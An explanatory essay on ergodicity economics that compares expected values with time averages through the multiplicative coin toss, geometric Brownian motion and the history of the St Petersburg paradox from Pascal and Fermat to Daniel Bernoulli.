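# Expected values, time averages and the critique of how economics models randomness

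## What is the critique, and what do "expected value", "time average" and "ergodic" mean?

Economists usually model a risky choice with an expected value, the average of all possible outcomes at one moment, each weighted by its probability. The idea goes back to 1654, when the mathematicians Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat used it to divide the stakes of an unfinished game, and it is still used in various forms throughout modern decision theory and asset pricing. Since about 2010 the physicist Ole Peters has argued that this practice rests on an old mistake. The resulting research programme is called ergodicity economics.

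Peters gave the critique its best-known form in *The ergodicity problem in economics*, published in *Nature Physics* in December 2019. Part of his argument is historical. The basic concepts of risk date from the seventeenth century, but physicists only began to ask in the nineteenth whether the average over everything that might happen, the expected value, equals the average that a single system goes through over time. By then the theory of risky choice had taken shape, and on Peters's account economists kept using the expected value without asking whether the two averages were equal. A person lives through only one sequence of events and cannot pool the results of all the possible ones. If the two averages differ, the expected value does not describe what any one person experiences over time. In the standard example, a repeated coin toss adds 50% to a player's wealth on heads and removes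 40% on tails. Expected wealth grows by 5% a round, but a player who keeps going loses about 5% a round in the long run.

Peters works at the London Mathematical Laboratory and the Santa Fe Institute, and has developed the argument with Alexander Adamou and the late Murray Gell-Mann, a Nobel laureate in physics. Most economists who have responded in print reject it. *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020) disputes the article's charge that mainstream theory makes "an indiscriminate assumption of ergodicity", arguing that the theory assumes nothing about processes in time. *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience* (Toda, 2023) objects that the programme has produced almost nothing testable. Much of this dispute depends on what the terms mean.

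### Two ways to take an average

A random variable is a list of possible values with a probability attached to each. For one roll of a fair die the values run from 1 to 6 and each has probability 1/6. To get the expected value, written ⟨x⟩, one multiplies every value by its probability and adds up:

⟨x⟩ = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

For the die, the expected value is 3.5, which no single roll can produce. Physicists call the expected value the ensemble average because the average over N separate copies of the experiment approaches it as N grows without limit.

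Time does not appear anywhere in this definition. Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, make a point of it: a random variable is only a set of pairs of numbers, and to say anything about what happens later one needs a stochastic process, meaning a random quantity that takes a value x(1), x(2), x(3) and so on at successive moments. Along one history of such a process one can take a time average, the average of the values as the history grows long:

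x̄ = the limit of (x(1) + x(2) + … + x(T)) / T as T → ∞

A quantity is ergodic, in the sense that matters for the critique, when the two results agree:

x̄ = ⟨x⟩

Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, spell out two requirements behind this equation. The expected value has to be a constant, the same at every moment, and the average over a finite stretch of time has to converge to that constant with probability one as the stretch lengthens. ("With probability one" leaves room for freak histories, such as a die that lands on six for ever, whose combined probability is zero.)

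Dice meet both requirements. If one person rolls a die ten thousand times, or ten thousand people roll one die each, the average will typically be within about 0.02 of 3.5. Nobody could tell from the results alone which experiment produced them, because each roll is independent of the others and the die stays the same throughout.

The time average can differ from the expected value even without growth or compounding. Suppose a bag holds two trick dice, one with a 1 on every face and one with a 6 on every face. Each person draws a die at random, keeps it and rolls it forever. The average over many people is again close to 3.5, but each person's time average is exactly 1 or exactly 6, however long they roll, because the first draw puts them in one of two groups that never mix. *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (Peters, 2010) describes the general case. When the long-run frequencies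 depend on the starting point, the time average in general does too, and the expected value cannot be used in its place.

### Where the question came from

Physicists met the problem in the theory of gases. Peters explains that the pressure of a gas on the wall of its container is a time average. It is the rate at which molecules transfer momentum to the wall, averaged over a period that is long compared with the gap between impacts. Calculating it directly would mean following every molecule, and a modest quantity of gas holds something like 10²⁴ of them. Ludwig Boltzmann, in 1871, and James Clerk Maxwell, in 1879, instead averaged over an ensemble, an imaginary collection of copies of the gas in all the states it might be in, suitably weighted. They wanted a time average but used the ensemble average because they could compute it. Peters attributes the success of this substitution to equilibrium.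 Pressure and temperature in a gas at rest do not drift, so leaving time out of the calculation does little harm.

The ergodic hypothesis came to justify this step. In Boltzmann's version, the atoms of a warm body pass over time through all the positions and velocities that their total energy allows. Boltzmann never fully trusted it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boltzmann's Work in Statistical Physics* (2004), the point is marked as dubious in a handwritten note in his own copy of an 1868 paper, and he acknowledged in the 1871 paper stating the hypothesis that no proof existed. The hypothesis is false if taken literally, because the mathematicians Rosenthal and Plancherel showed in 1913 that no single path can visit every point of the space of states in a realistic gas model. George Birkhoff in 1931 and John von Neumann in 1932 provided a workable theory by establishing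 the precise conditions under which time averages and ensemble averages agree. These conditions are still hard to check for particular systems. According to Reichert's *The Ergodic Hypothesis* (2023), it took almost fifty years to get from a proof for one billiard ball on a table to a proof for many hard spheres in an idealised container.

The critics seem to date the ergodicity question too early. The London Mathematical Laboratory's *Ergodicity Economics*, the programme's own website, traces the question of whether expected values reflect what happens over time to the 1870s, and Peters describes Boltzmann and Maxwell as worried about substituting one for the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no evidence that Boltzmann used the ergodic hypothesis to justify equating the two averages. He moved between them without comment, and Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest drew the connection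 in a 1911 survey and read it back into the earlier work. If that is right, the question in its present form is some forty years younger than the critics say. This does little damage to their case, since either date falls long after Daniel Bernoulli put forward the first theory of utility in 1738, but it does shorten the period in which economists could have known about the problem.

### Wealth that adds and wealth that multiplies

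Wealth differs from a gas in equilibrium because it usually grows or shrinks, and because what a person has today depends on what they had yesterday. The critics use the word "dynamic" for a rule for how yesterday's wealth leads to today's, and two such rules matter for most of what follows.

Under additive dynamics, wealth changes by amounts that do not depend on its current level. The simplest case is a random walk, in which a player with $1,000 repeatedly tosses a fair coin, winning $1 on heads and losing $1 on tails. The changes are ergodic, like rolls of a die, because their expected value is zero and their average along one history also tends to zero. Wealth is not ergodic, because its expected value stays at $1,000 but the player's average wealth over the game does not settle there. That average is typically about $6 away from $1,000 after 100 tosses and about $58 away after 10,000.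 The gap grows because every win or loss stays in the total. If the player instead wins 50 cents or loses 40 cents, wealth also fails the requirement of a constant expected value. Expected wealth rises by 5 cents a toss, so a time average has no constant to approach. The changes remain ergodic, with both averages at 5 cents.

So a quantity that is not ergodic can have changes that are. Peters and Gell-Mann use this to defend the seventeenth-century rule for wealth that follows additive dynamics. In that case, a person who always takes the gamble with the highest expected change in wealth also does best over a long time.

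Under multiplicative dynamics wealth changes by factors, so gains and losses compound. Each round multiplies the player's wealth by some random number r, say 1.5 or 0.6. Now the changes in wealth are not ergodic either, because their size depends on how much the player has left. Something ergodic does survive, and a logarithm finds it, since logarithms turn multiplication into addition:

ln W(t+1) = ln W(t) + ln r

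The logarithm of wealth therefore also follows a random walk, and the time average of its changes equals their expected value for the same reason as with the dollar changes. The average change per round is the time-average growth rate, the rate at which one person's wealth grows over a long time.

Which rule applies depends on circumstances. Peters and Adamou suggest additive dynamics for someone who lives on wages and has no savings, and multiplicative dynamics for someone with a lot of invested capital. Additive dynamics give a millionaire and a pauper the same chance of gaining $10,000, which is unrealistic, whereas multiplicative dynamics give them the same chance of gaining 1%. The distinction matters little when the stakes are tiny. Peters and Gell-Mann note that the early theory developed around recreational gambling, where players bet an insignificant part of their wealth and the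 expected value in money was good enough.

### How loosely Peters uses the word

Mathematicians define "ergodic" more strictly. Reichert's definition starts with a stationary measure, which is an assignment of probabilities to the possible states that stays the same as time passes, so the system is as likely to be in a given region tomorrow as it is today. The system is then ergodic if, from almost every starting point, the fraction of time it spends in each region equals that region's probability. The trick dice have a stationary measure but don't meet this condition, so they are non-ergodic in the strict sense. A random walk spreads out forever and has no stationary probabilities, so the strict definition doesn't apply to it. Peters and Adamou say openly that they use "ergodic" to mean only that the time average equals the expected value.

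Peters and Gell-Mann are entitled to define the term this way, but their definition makes almost any quantity with a trend non-ergodic. Even a savings account that pays a guaranteed 2% a year is non-ergodic, because its balance keeps growing. Knowing only that wealth is not ergodic therefore tells us little about whether expected values mislead, and Toda's complaint that the phrase "indiscriminate assumption of ergodicity" has no clear meaning has some merit. A more useful question is whether expected wealth grows at the same rate as the wealth of one person followed for a long time. It does under additive dynamics, even though wealth is not ergodic, but the two rates differ under multiplicative dynamics with any randomness, which is where the critique applies.

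### Utility

Economists seldom assume that people maximise expected money. Their standard model is expected utility theory, in which a utility function u gives the value a particular person attaches to each level of wealth. The person chooses the gamble with the highest expected utility, p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ), where each x is a possible level of wealth and each p is its probability. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the last, the person is cautious about risk. Suppose somebody with $100, whose utility is the logarithm of wealth, has an even chance of winning or losing $50. The expected change in money is zero, but the gamble has the same expected utility as a certain $86.60, so this person would refuse it and would pay up to $13.40 to avoid it. Economists have long known that real choices often violate the theory, and many prefer more elaborate versions, but Toda describes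 it as a benchmark that most of them find useful. Peters objects that the theory still averages over outcomes of which only one will occur. Doctor and colleagues reply that a person can rank gambles by an average without ever receiving it.

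## What happens to one player when gains and losses multiply?

In the repeated coin toss, the player stakes everything on every round. Heads multiplies wealth by 1.5, tails multiplies it by 0.6, and the next round starts from the result. (A player who holds back enough money each round can turn the long-run loss into a gain. The Kelly criterion deals with how much to bet.) The average of the two factors is 1.05. Because the tosses are independent, the expected value of the product of the factors equals the product of their expected values. Expected wealth after T rounds is therefore 1.05ᵀ times the starting sum, or about 131 times after 100 rounds.

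A single player's result depends only on the number of heads, H, since multiplication gives the same answer in any order:

W(T) = W(0) × 1.5ᴴ × 0.6ᵀ⁻ᴴ

Over many rounds, the share of heads approaches one half by the law of large numbers, so there is about one tail for every head. Each such pair multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Losing 10% every two rounds means a factor of √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round, or a time-average growth rate of (ln 1.5 + ln 0.6)/2 ≈ −0.053. In *The Peters Paradox*, the economist Roger Farmer points out that the coin is fair on every toss and that the puzzle concerns only the wealth that a sequence of tosses produces.

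The two rates soon pull apart. The table gives wealth as a multiple of the starting sum.

| Rounds | Expected wealth | Median wealth | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 25% |
| 10 | 1.63 | 0.59 | 38% |
| 100 | 131 | 0.005 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10⁻²³ | about 1 in 7,000 |

The median player over 100 rounds throws 50 heads and ends with 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005 times the starting sum, so $100 becomes 52 cents. A player needs at least 56 heads to come out ahead, because 55 heads leave only about half the original money. A fair coin gives 56 or more heads in 100 tosses about 13.6% of the time.

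Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) explain the game through its first two rounds in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*. Starting from $100, the four equally likely results are $225, $90, $90 and $36. They average $110.25, yet only one of the four is a gain. Two rounds make the game look a little worse than it is, because after three rounds a player with two heads is ahead, which brings the chance of being ahead back up to 50%. That chance falls towards zero only over many more rounds.

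Losses can ruin a player even when they are rare. Koolen (2023), in *Concentration Occurs on the Log-scale*, describes a game in which the player wins nine rounds out of ten. A win multiplies the stake by 1.1 and a loss multiplies it by 0.25, so the expected factor is 1.015. After 1,000 rounds, a player who starts with $1 has expected wealth of about $3 million, but only about one chance in 27,000 of having at least $1 left.

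### Who holds the expected wealth

Most players lose nearly everything, so the 131-fold average gain must come from the rest. Grouping players by their number of heads shows which ones hold the most wealth. Swapping one tail for a head makes a player 2.5 times richer (1.5 divided by 0.6). Above 50 heads, each extra head also makes players rarer, but at first by less than a factor of 2.5, so the total wealth of each successive group keeps rising. It peaks at 71 or 72 heads out of 100, beyond which the number of players drops by more than a factor of 2.5 with each extra head. A player with 71 heads has multiplied the starting sum by about 1.17 million. Only about one player in 62,000 throws that many heads or more, but these players account for over half of the expected value.

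In *Ergodicity economics a primer*, Collins simulated 10,000 players who each started with $100. After 100 rounds, 86% had lost money and the median player had 52 cents. The mean was $16,697, higher than the expected value of about $13,150, but one player who got 71 heads and 29 tails had $117,183,281, or 70% of all the money. Without that player, the mean was about $4,980. Only about one in seven groups of 10,000 would include anyone this lucky, so most repeats of the simulation would give a mean well below the expected value.

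The same thing happens in other settings where many random factors multiply, as when a hammer breaks a rock into ever smaller pieces. Clark University's *Random multiplicative processes*, a teaching page that draws on a 1990 tutorial by the physicist Sidney Redner, states that, in general, rare events in the tail of the distribution determine the average of a random product.

### Many players first, or many rounds first

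Peters's *The infamous coin toss* derives the two growth rates by taking two different limits. The first lets the number of players go to infinity, so that exactly half of them throw heads in each round. The second follows one player as the number of rounds goes to infinity.

Both calculations remove chance by letting a quantity go to infinity, and the result depends on which quantity goes first. Suppose N players each play T rounds, and define the growth rate as the logarithm of the factor by which their average wealth changes, divided by T. If N goes to infinity first, the growth rate is ln 1.05 ≈ 0.049 for every T. If T goes to infinity first, the growth rate is −0.053 for every finite N, even a billion.

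The second result holds even for a billion players, some of whom ought to be very lucky. The group's average wealth is at most the wealth of its richest player and at least that wealth divided by N. On a logarithmic scale these bounds differ by ln N, which is fixed, so its effect on the growth rate shrinks to zero over many rounds. The average must therefore grow at the same long-run rate as the richest player's wealth, and that rate is −0.053 for every member of a finite group.

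Repeating a game with a favourable expected value is sound when the stakes stay the same size. In the coin toss, where the player always stakes their whole wealth, the money is bound to shrink. Peters and Gell-Mann quote a 1959 textbook by Herman Chernoff and Lincoln Moses that misses this distinction, advising readers to repeat any game with a favourable expected value because the player's money is bound to increase eventually.

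### The continuous version

Finance rarely works with coin tosses. Its standard model of noisy compound growth is geometric Brownian motion, in which wealth x changes by a small random percentage at every moment:

dx = x(μ dt + σ dW)

Here dt is a short interval of time. The drift μ is the average proportional growth per unit of time, and the volatility σ sets the size of the fluctuations. For each interval, dW is a new random draw from a bell curve with mean zero and variance dt.

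The expected value is the easy part. The draw dW averages zero whatever the current level of wealth, so the noise drops out and leaves d⟨x⟩ = μ⟨x⟩ dt. Expected wealth therefore grows at the rate μ:

⟨x(t)⟩ = x(0) exp(μt)

For a single path one needs the logarithm. If wealth changes by a small proportion ε, its logarithm changes by ln(1 + ε) ≈ ε − ε²/2. In ordinary calculus one throws the ε² away, because the square of a tiny step is negligible next to the step itself. That fails here. The variance of dW is dt, so a typical draw has a size of about √dt, and its square is about as large as dt. The squared terms are therefore of the same order as the drift, and over many steps they add up to σ² dt per interval instead of vanishing:

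d ln x = (μ − σ²/2) dt + σ dW

Adding up the steps gives the solution:

x(t) = x(0) exp[(μ − σ²/2)t + σW(t)]

The accumulated noise W(t) has a typical size of √t, so dividing by t to get a growth rate makes it vanish in the long run. With probability one, the growth rate approaches μ − σ²/2.

The extra term is Itô's correction, named after the mathematician Kiyosi Itô. It arises because a rise and a fall of equal percentage leave a net loss. A gain of 10% followed by a loss of 10% leaves 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of the original sum, a loss of 1% over two steps. That is half a per cent per step, or 0.1²/2, and the loss grows with the square of the swing. Fluctuations therefore slow the growth of a single path without changing the expected value.

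*Ergodicity breaking in geometric Brownian motion* (Peters and Klein, 2012) uses μ = 0.05 and σ² = 0.2 in its simulations. These values are close to those of the coin toss, whose proportional changes have a mean of 0.05 and a variance of 0.2025. The expected value grows at a rate of 0.05 per unit of time, but a single path's long-run growth rate is 0.05 − 0.2/2 = −0.05, so it shrinks. After 100 units, the expected value is e⁵ ≈ 148 times the starting sum, the median is e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.007 times, and about 13% of paths are above their starting value.

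The fluctuations in the coin toss are violent. A broad share index has a volatility of roughly 20% a year, which makes σ²/2 only 0.02. If the drift is 7%, one investor's long-run growth rate is 5%. Over thirty years the expected value grows to about 8.2 times the initial investment and the median to about 4.5 times, so the gap is large but the median investor still gains. An investor loses in the long run, as in the coin toss, only when volatility is so high that σ²/2 exceeds the drift.

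### How large must a group be, and for how long?

Real games have finitely many players and rounds, so the two growth rates describe different stages of play. The group's average wealth follows the expected value for a while, then falls behind, and eventually shrinks the way a single player's wealth does.

Kabluchko (2009), in *Limiting Distributions for Sums of Independent Random Products*, gives an exact threshold, which he notes that others had proved before him. Let the group size grow with the number of rounds as N = exp(cT). The ratio of the group's average to the expected value tends to 1 only if c is larger than

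c₁ = φ′(1) − φ(1)

where φ(t) is the logarithm of the expected value of the factor raised to the power t. For the coin toss φ(t) = ln[(1.5ᵗ + 0.6ᵗ)/2], which gives φ(1) ≈ 0.049, φ′(1) ≈ 0.144 and c₁ ≈ 0.095. The number has a plain meaning. The expected value depends on players who throw about 71% heads, and the share of such players falls by roughly 9% with each round. To keep some of them on board, the group has to grow by about 10% for every extra round.

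That puts the threshold at about 13,000 players for 100 rounds and about 170 million for 200. These figures are approximate because the theorem applies in the limit as the number of rounds goes to infinity. Doubling the number of players adds only about seven rounds. The slides for *Time for a change*, a lecture at Gresham College in London (Peters, 2012), show averages over 20, 1,000 and a million players for an hour, with one toss a minute. An hour requires only about 300 players, so the two larger groups are big enough. If everyone alive played, their average would keep up with the expected value for about 240 rounds, or four hours.

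Collins extended the simulation of 10,000 players to 1,000 rounds. Their average wealth had a large peak around round 400, long after it had begun to lag behind the expected value, but had fallen to $24 by the end. One player then held 98.5% of the group's total wealth.

In the continuous model, too, the time a group's average stays close to the expected value grows with the logarithm of the group's size. Peters and Klein simulated groups of 1 to 1,024 paths and recorded when the median group's average first differed from the expected value by as much as the starting sum. For a group of N paths, this took about 9.5 + 3.9 ln N units of time. It took about 9 units for a single path and about 36 for a group of 1,024.

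Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The sum of log-normal variates in geometric Brownian motion*, show what happens inside the group. They derive an exact expression for the expected growth rate of the logarithm of its average:

μ − (σ²/2) × ⟨Σxᵢ² / (Σxᵢ)²⟩

The fraction of Itô's correction that applies to a group of N people is the sum of the squares of their shares of the total wealth. At the start every share is 1/N, so the fraction is also 1/N, and very little of the correction applies to a large group. The fraction rises as the shares become unequal. Once one member owns almost everything, it is close to 1 and almost the full correction of σ²/2 applies, because the group's average now depends on one person's luck. Peters and Adamou estimate that this change happens at about t = 2 ln N / σ², which is 55 units of time in their example of 256 paths with σ² = 0.2.

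At a volatility of 20% a year, the same formula gives 50 × ln N years, so a thousand independent investors could expect their average to track the expected value for more than three centuries. For a population the size of a country, this time limit hardly matters. *The Two Growth Rates of the Economy* (2020) tests this by simulation and finds that average income in a model population as large as a typical nation grows at very nearly the rate of the expected value. A larger group's average tracks the expected value for longer only if its members' returns are independent. Investors who all hold the same shares get the same returns, so adding more of them does not bring their average closer to the expected value. Even when a group's average keeps up, most of its members are poorer than that average unless they share their winnings.

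### Luck, the long run and preferences

A player's growth rate is certain to match the time average only in the limit of infinitely many rounds. Before that, wealth depends on both the trend and luck, and luck can have the larger effect for a long time. In the coin toss, the trend lowers the logarithm of wealth by 0.053 a round, while the standard deviation of the random part after T rounds is about 0.46√T. The trend's total effect equals this standard deviation after about 76 rounds. With more realistic numbers, this takes much longer. If two independent funds each have a volatility of 20% a year and their long-run growth rates differ by one percentage point, the better fund is certain to be ahead in the end, but its accumulated advantage takes 800 years to equal one standard deviation of the difference due to luck.

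The calculation also doesn't establish what anyone should prefer. Peters (2019) asks whether readers would risk losing 40% of their house, car and life savings on one toss. Many people would refuse, but if the toss happens only once, they can't be refusing because of the long run. *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (2025) raises the same problem. Peters and Gell-Mann admit that their methods give little insight into one-shot gambles, though they regard such gambles as ill-conceived, because any loss limits what a person can bet afterwards. That reasoning is fair for large losses but weak for small ones.

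People who agree on all the numbers can still make different choices, even over many rounds. Collins calculates that someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth would turn down a single toss, because its expected utility is 4.55 and that of keeping the $100 is 4.61. Someone who cares only about expected money would accept that toss and a hundred more. So might someone who is happy to pay $100 for a one-in-62,000 chance of more than $100 million, knowing they will almost certainly lose the money. This person has made no mistake in arithmetic, so calling the choice irrational requires a further premise about what people ought to want. Peters and Gell-Mann supply one when they propose to define rationality as maximising the time-average growth of wealth.

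## How did economics come to judge gambles by expected values?

Expected value began as a way of dividing money between two people. In 1654 a gambling nobleman, the Chevalier de Méré, asked Pascal how two players should split the pot if they have to abandon a game before either has won the set number of rounds needed to take it. Pascal worked out an answer that summer in letters with Fermat.

In 1494 the Italian mathematician Luca Pacioli proposed dividing the pot of an unfinished game in proportion to the rounds each player had won. Under his rule, a player who has won the only round so far takes everything, even in a race to a hundred wins. People could also think it fair to give the pot to whoever is ahead, or to return both players' stakes. Peters therefore calls the problem a moral question, which mathematics can help with but cannot settle alone.

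### Dividing an unfinished game

Richard Pulskamp's English translation of the letters, *Correspondence on the Problem of Points* (Pascal and Fermat, 2009), includes an example from Pascal. Two players each stake 32 pistoles (gold coins), and the first to win three rounds takes all 64. They stop when one has won two rounds and the other has won one. If they played another round and the leader won, the leader would take all 64. If the leader lost, the score would be level and each would take back 32. Pascal reasons that the leader is sure of 32 pistoles either way, and that each player has an equal chance of getting the other 32. They should therefore split that 32 equally, which gives the leader 48 and the opponent 16. The leader's 48 is the expected value of playing another round, half of 64 plus half of 32.

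Pascal then works backwards. At two rounds to nil, the next round will entitle the leader to either 64 or the 48 just calculated, so his fair share is 56. At one round to nil, the next round will entitle him to either 56 or 32, so his fair share is 44.

Fermat counted possibilities instead. When the leader is ahead by one round to nil, he needs two more wins and his opponent needs three, so four more rounds are certain to decide the match. Those rounds can turn out in 16 equally likely ways, and the leader gets his two wins in 11 of them. His share is therefore 11/16 of 64, which is again 44. The mathematician Roberval objected that the match might end after two or three more rounds, so Fermat was counting rounds that nobody would play. Pascal answered that playing them anyway could not change who won. Peters regards this counting of imagined futures as the revolutionary step, and compares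 it to averaging over parallel universes.

Both players in this example have already paid, and they are deciding how to divide the pot rather than whether to gamble. The argument depends on neither having a better claim to the disputed money. It doesn't require repeating the game or knowing how either player feels about risk. Expected values also suit a division because the shares always add up to the pot. If two cautious players each received what the unfinished game was worth to them, allowing for their dislike of risk, some of the money would be left over.

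The London Mathematical Laboratory's history of the subject traces the first economic model of behaviour under uncertainty to these letters. In that model, people choose whatever has the highest expected value. The letters contain the calculation, but the idea that it should guide people's choices came later.

### From a fair share to a price

In 1657, the Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens took a large step towards judging gambles by expected values in a short book on games of chance. He wrote that if someone hides 3 shillings in one hand and 7 in the other and lets him pick, "it is the same thing as if he should give me 5 shillings". With no second player claiming a share, the expected value has become the price at which one person would exchange a chance for cash.

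Huygens took that price as a starting point, and fairness between two claimants cannot justify it. The price does not depend on how far apart the outcomes are. By the same reasoning, a gift of 5 shillings is equivalent to a coin toss that wins 1,005 shillings or loses 995, which few people would accept.

Others soon used the new mathematics for prediction and pricing. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley used records of births and deaths to work out what to charge for a life annuity, a regular payment that lasts until the buyer dies. An office that sells thousands of annuities will pay out close to the average per customer, so the expected value is a sensible basis for its prices. But each buyer has only one life, and may die the next year or collect for forty years.

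### A gamble with an infinite expected value

Nicolas Bernoulli, a Swiss mathematician, found a case in which Huygens's rule gives an absurd answer. In September 1713 he wrote to Pierre Rémond de Montmort, the author of a book on games of chance, about a game in which a player rolls a die until a six appears. The prize is one coin if the six appears on the first roll. Each further roll doubles the prize and multiplies the probability of winning it by 5/6, so each term in the expected value is 5/3 times the one before, and the sum grows without limit. Montmort replied that the problem was easy and only required adding up a series, though he does not seem to have tried to do so.

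Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, replaced the die with a coin in 1728. In the usual modern version, a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize is $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three and so on. The expected value is:

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

This sum is infinite, so anyone who follows expected value should give up everything they own for a ticket. Yet half of all players win $2, three quarters win no more than $4, and only one in 512 wins more than $1,000. The eighteenth-century version starts at one ducat instead of $2, which halves every term but leaves the sum infinite. The gamble is called the St Petersburg paradox after the academy whose journal published the best-known answer.

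Some answers keep the expected-value rule but change the gamble. No bank could pay the largest prizes, and capping them at even a billion dollars makes the expected value small. Cramer instead assumed that winning more than 2²⁴ ducats, about 17 million, would give the player no more pleasure than winning 2²⁴. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring any outcome with a probability below 1 in 10,000. He noted that a healthy man of 56 does not worry about dying in the next 24 hours, although mortality tables put that risk at about 1 in 10,000.

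The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* discusses objections both to ignoring very small probabilities and to doubting that the bank will pay. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷, so a fixed threshold like Buffon's would lead us to ignore every order, although one of them must come up. Doubting the bank avoids the infinite expected value only for someone who is certain that it will not pay, because an infinite value multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite.

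### Daniel Bernoulli changes what is averaged

In a Latin paper of 1738, translated as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli, 1954), Nicolas's cousin Daniel Bernoulli gave the answer that shaped economics. He argues that the old rule suits a judge who has to treat everyone alike, but that people judging their own prospects should consider their own circumstances. In his example, a very poor man finds a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. The poor man would be wise to sell it for 9,000 ducats, and a rich man would be wise to buy it at that price. No single valuation is right for both, so Bernoulli discards the rule.

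He replaces money with utility. A small gain, he supposes, adds utility in proportion to its size and in inverse proportion to the wealth W that the person already has:

du = b dW / W

Here b is a constant. Adding up these small steps makes utility a logarithm of wealth, so doubling one's money always adds the same amount of utility. Bernoulli counts earning power as part of wealth, so a beggar who would want 100 ducats to give up begging forever has a wealth of 100 ducats. He also admits exceptions, such as a rich prisoner who needs exactly 2,000 more ducats to buy his freedom.

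The new rule can explain why people buy insurance. In Bernoulli's example, a merchant is having goods worth 10,000 rubles shipped to St Petersburg on a route where five ships in a hundred sink. Insurance costs 800 rubles, but the expected loss is only 500, so a merchant who cared only about expected money would not buy it. With logarithmic utility, he should insure if he owns less than 5,043 rubles besides the goods, and anyone with more than 14,243 rubles gains by selling him the policy. Both can gain expected utility from the contract, even though the insurer's expected profit of 300 rubles is the merchant's expected loss.

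For the St Petersburg gamble, the most a player should pay is the price c at which expected utility after buying a ticket equals the utility of not playing:

½ ln(W − c + 2) + ¼ ln(W − c + 4) + ⅛ ln(W − c + 8) + … = ln W

The sum on the left is finite, because each further toss halves the probability while adding at most ln 2 to the logarithm. Solving the equation numerically gives a price of $10.95 for a player with $1,000 and $20.87 for a player with $1 million. Prizes that are small compared with the player's wealth each add nearly their full expected value of $1 to the price, and much larger prizes add very little. Each time the player's wealth doubles, roughly one more prize becomes small in this sense, which adds about $1 to the price. A player would need more than 10²⁹ dollars for a $100 ticket to be worth buying.

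Cramer had also suggested that utility might follow the square root of money. Bernoulli reprints Cramer's letter and treats its theory as essentially the same as his own. The table compares the answers for prizes that start at $2, applying Cramer's square root to the player's total wealth.

| Rule | Most a player with $1,000 should pay |
|---|---|
| Expected value | no limit |
| Expected value, with prizes of at most $1 billion | $31 |
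| Cramer's cap at 2²⁴ | $25 |
| Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 | $13 |
| Square root of wealth | $13 |
| Logarithm of wealth | $11 |

The logarithm and the square root give ticket prices only $2 apart, so what people will pay is weak evidence for either. Bernoulli's main defence of the logarithm is that its results agree with experience. Nicolas was satisfied with the theory for a man judging his own prospects. But in a letter of 1732 he argued that a judge dividing money equitably between players, as in the problem Pascal and Fermat had solved, was in a different position.

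### The same logarithm as a growth rate

Peters arrives at Bernoulli's equation without using utility. A player with wealth W who buys a ticket for c and wins 2ⁿ has multiplied that wealth by (W − c + 2ⁿ)/W. In the long run half of the rounds end on the first toss, a quarter on the second and so on, so the time-average growth rate approaches:

½ ln[(W − c + 2)/W] + ¼ ln[(W − c + 4)/W] + ⅛ ln[(W − c + 8)/W] + …

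Setting this to zero gives the same equation as before, and so the same prices of $10.95 and $20.87. These prices are now the ones above which the player's wealth shrinks over time instead of growing. The logarithm comes from compounding, not from the player's tastes. On this view, Cramer's square root is a mistake about growth, whereas Bernoulli could accept it as another reasonable guess about psychology. Peters warns against concluding that the time average justifies logarithmic utility, because he thinks that confuses a physical fact about time with a theory of usefulness.

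The derivation relies on multiplicative dynamics. The formula gives the growth rate of repeated play if the ticket price and the prizes rise and fall with the player's wealth, but the prizes in Nicolas Bernoulli's gamble are fixed sums. Peters anticipates this objection and answers that over a long enough time a player will face equivalent decisions again, and that rounds of the same kind can be grouped because the order of multiplication does not matter.

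This answer is not fully convincing. If the same ticket is sold repeatedly at the same price, with the same dollar prizes, the dynamics are additive. The average prize per round then grows without limit, so its time average is infinite, like its expected value. A player who could borrow without limit would eventually come out ahead at any price, although at $20 a ticket this would take about a million rounds. Time by itself therefore does not remove the paradox, but compounding does, and so does a limit on what the player can lose before having to stop. Peters acknowledges elsewhere that other assumptions about the dynamics would replace the logarithm with another function.

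The finance professor Jayanth Varma (2013) makes a different objection to the argument in *Time Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox*. He replaces the coin with a single random number between 0 and 1, and pays out according to the position of its first non-zero binary digit. The prizes and probabilities are the same, but there is no sequence of tosses. This does not seem to refute Peters, who treats all the tosses in one game as instantaneous and measures time in repeated games, because Varma's version can also be repeated. A person who will be offered only one ticket is a harder case for Peters. Nicolas's letter does not mention repetition, and Peters can only suggest that our reluctance to pay much comes from instincts formed by a lifetime of risky decisions.

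### The slip in Bernoulli's paper

Bernoulli gives two conflicting rules for the highest price worth paying. In his general theory, he compares the utility a player would expect to gain from a free ticket with the utility the player would lose by paying and winning nothing. But the player pays whatever happens, so one must subtract the price from every possible prize before averaging the utilities, as in the equation above.

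The first rule fails even when there is no risk. Suppose somebody with $100 and logarithmic utility can buy a guaranteed $100. Receiving it for nothing would double their wealth and paying $50 for nothing would halve it, which are equal and opposite changes in utility. By this rule, they should therefore pay at most $50 for a certain $100. Peters says in *The trouble with Bernoulli 1738* that no amount of money would be worth that amount of money. The rule is correct for an even bet in which the player either wins one sum or loses another, a case Bernoulli works through later in his paper. He may have carried the reasoning over from that case.

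Bernoulli's slip matters little for the St Petersburg gamble. For a player with $1,000, the faulty rule puts the most he should pay to play at $10.85 instead of $10.95. Bernoulli also writes down the correct equation for the gamble itself. Peters's first paper on the paradox denied this, but his later essay accepts it.

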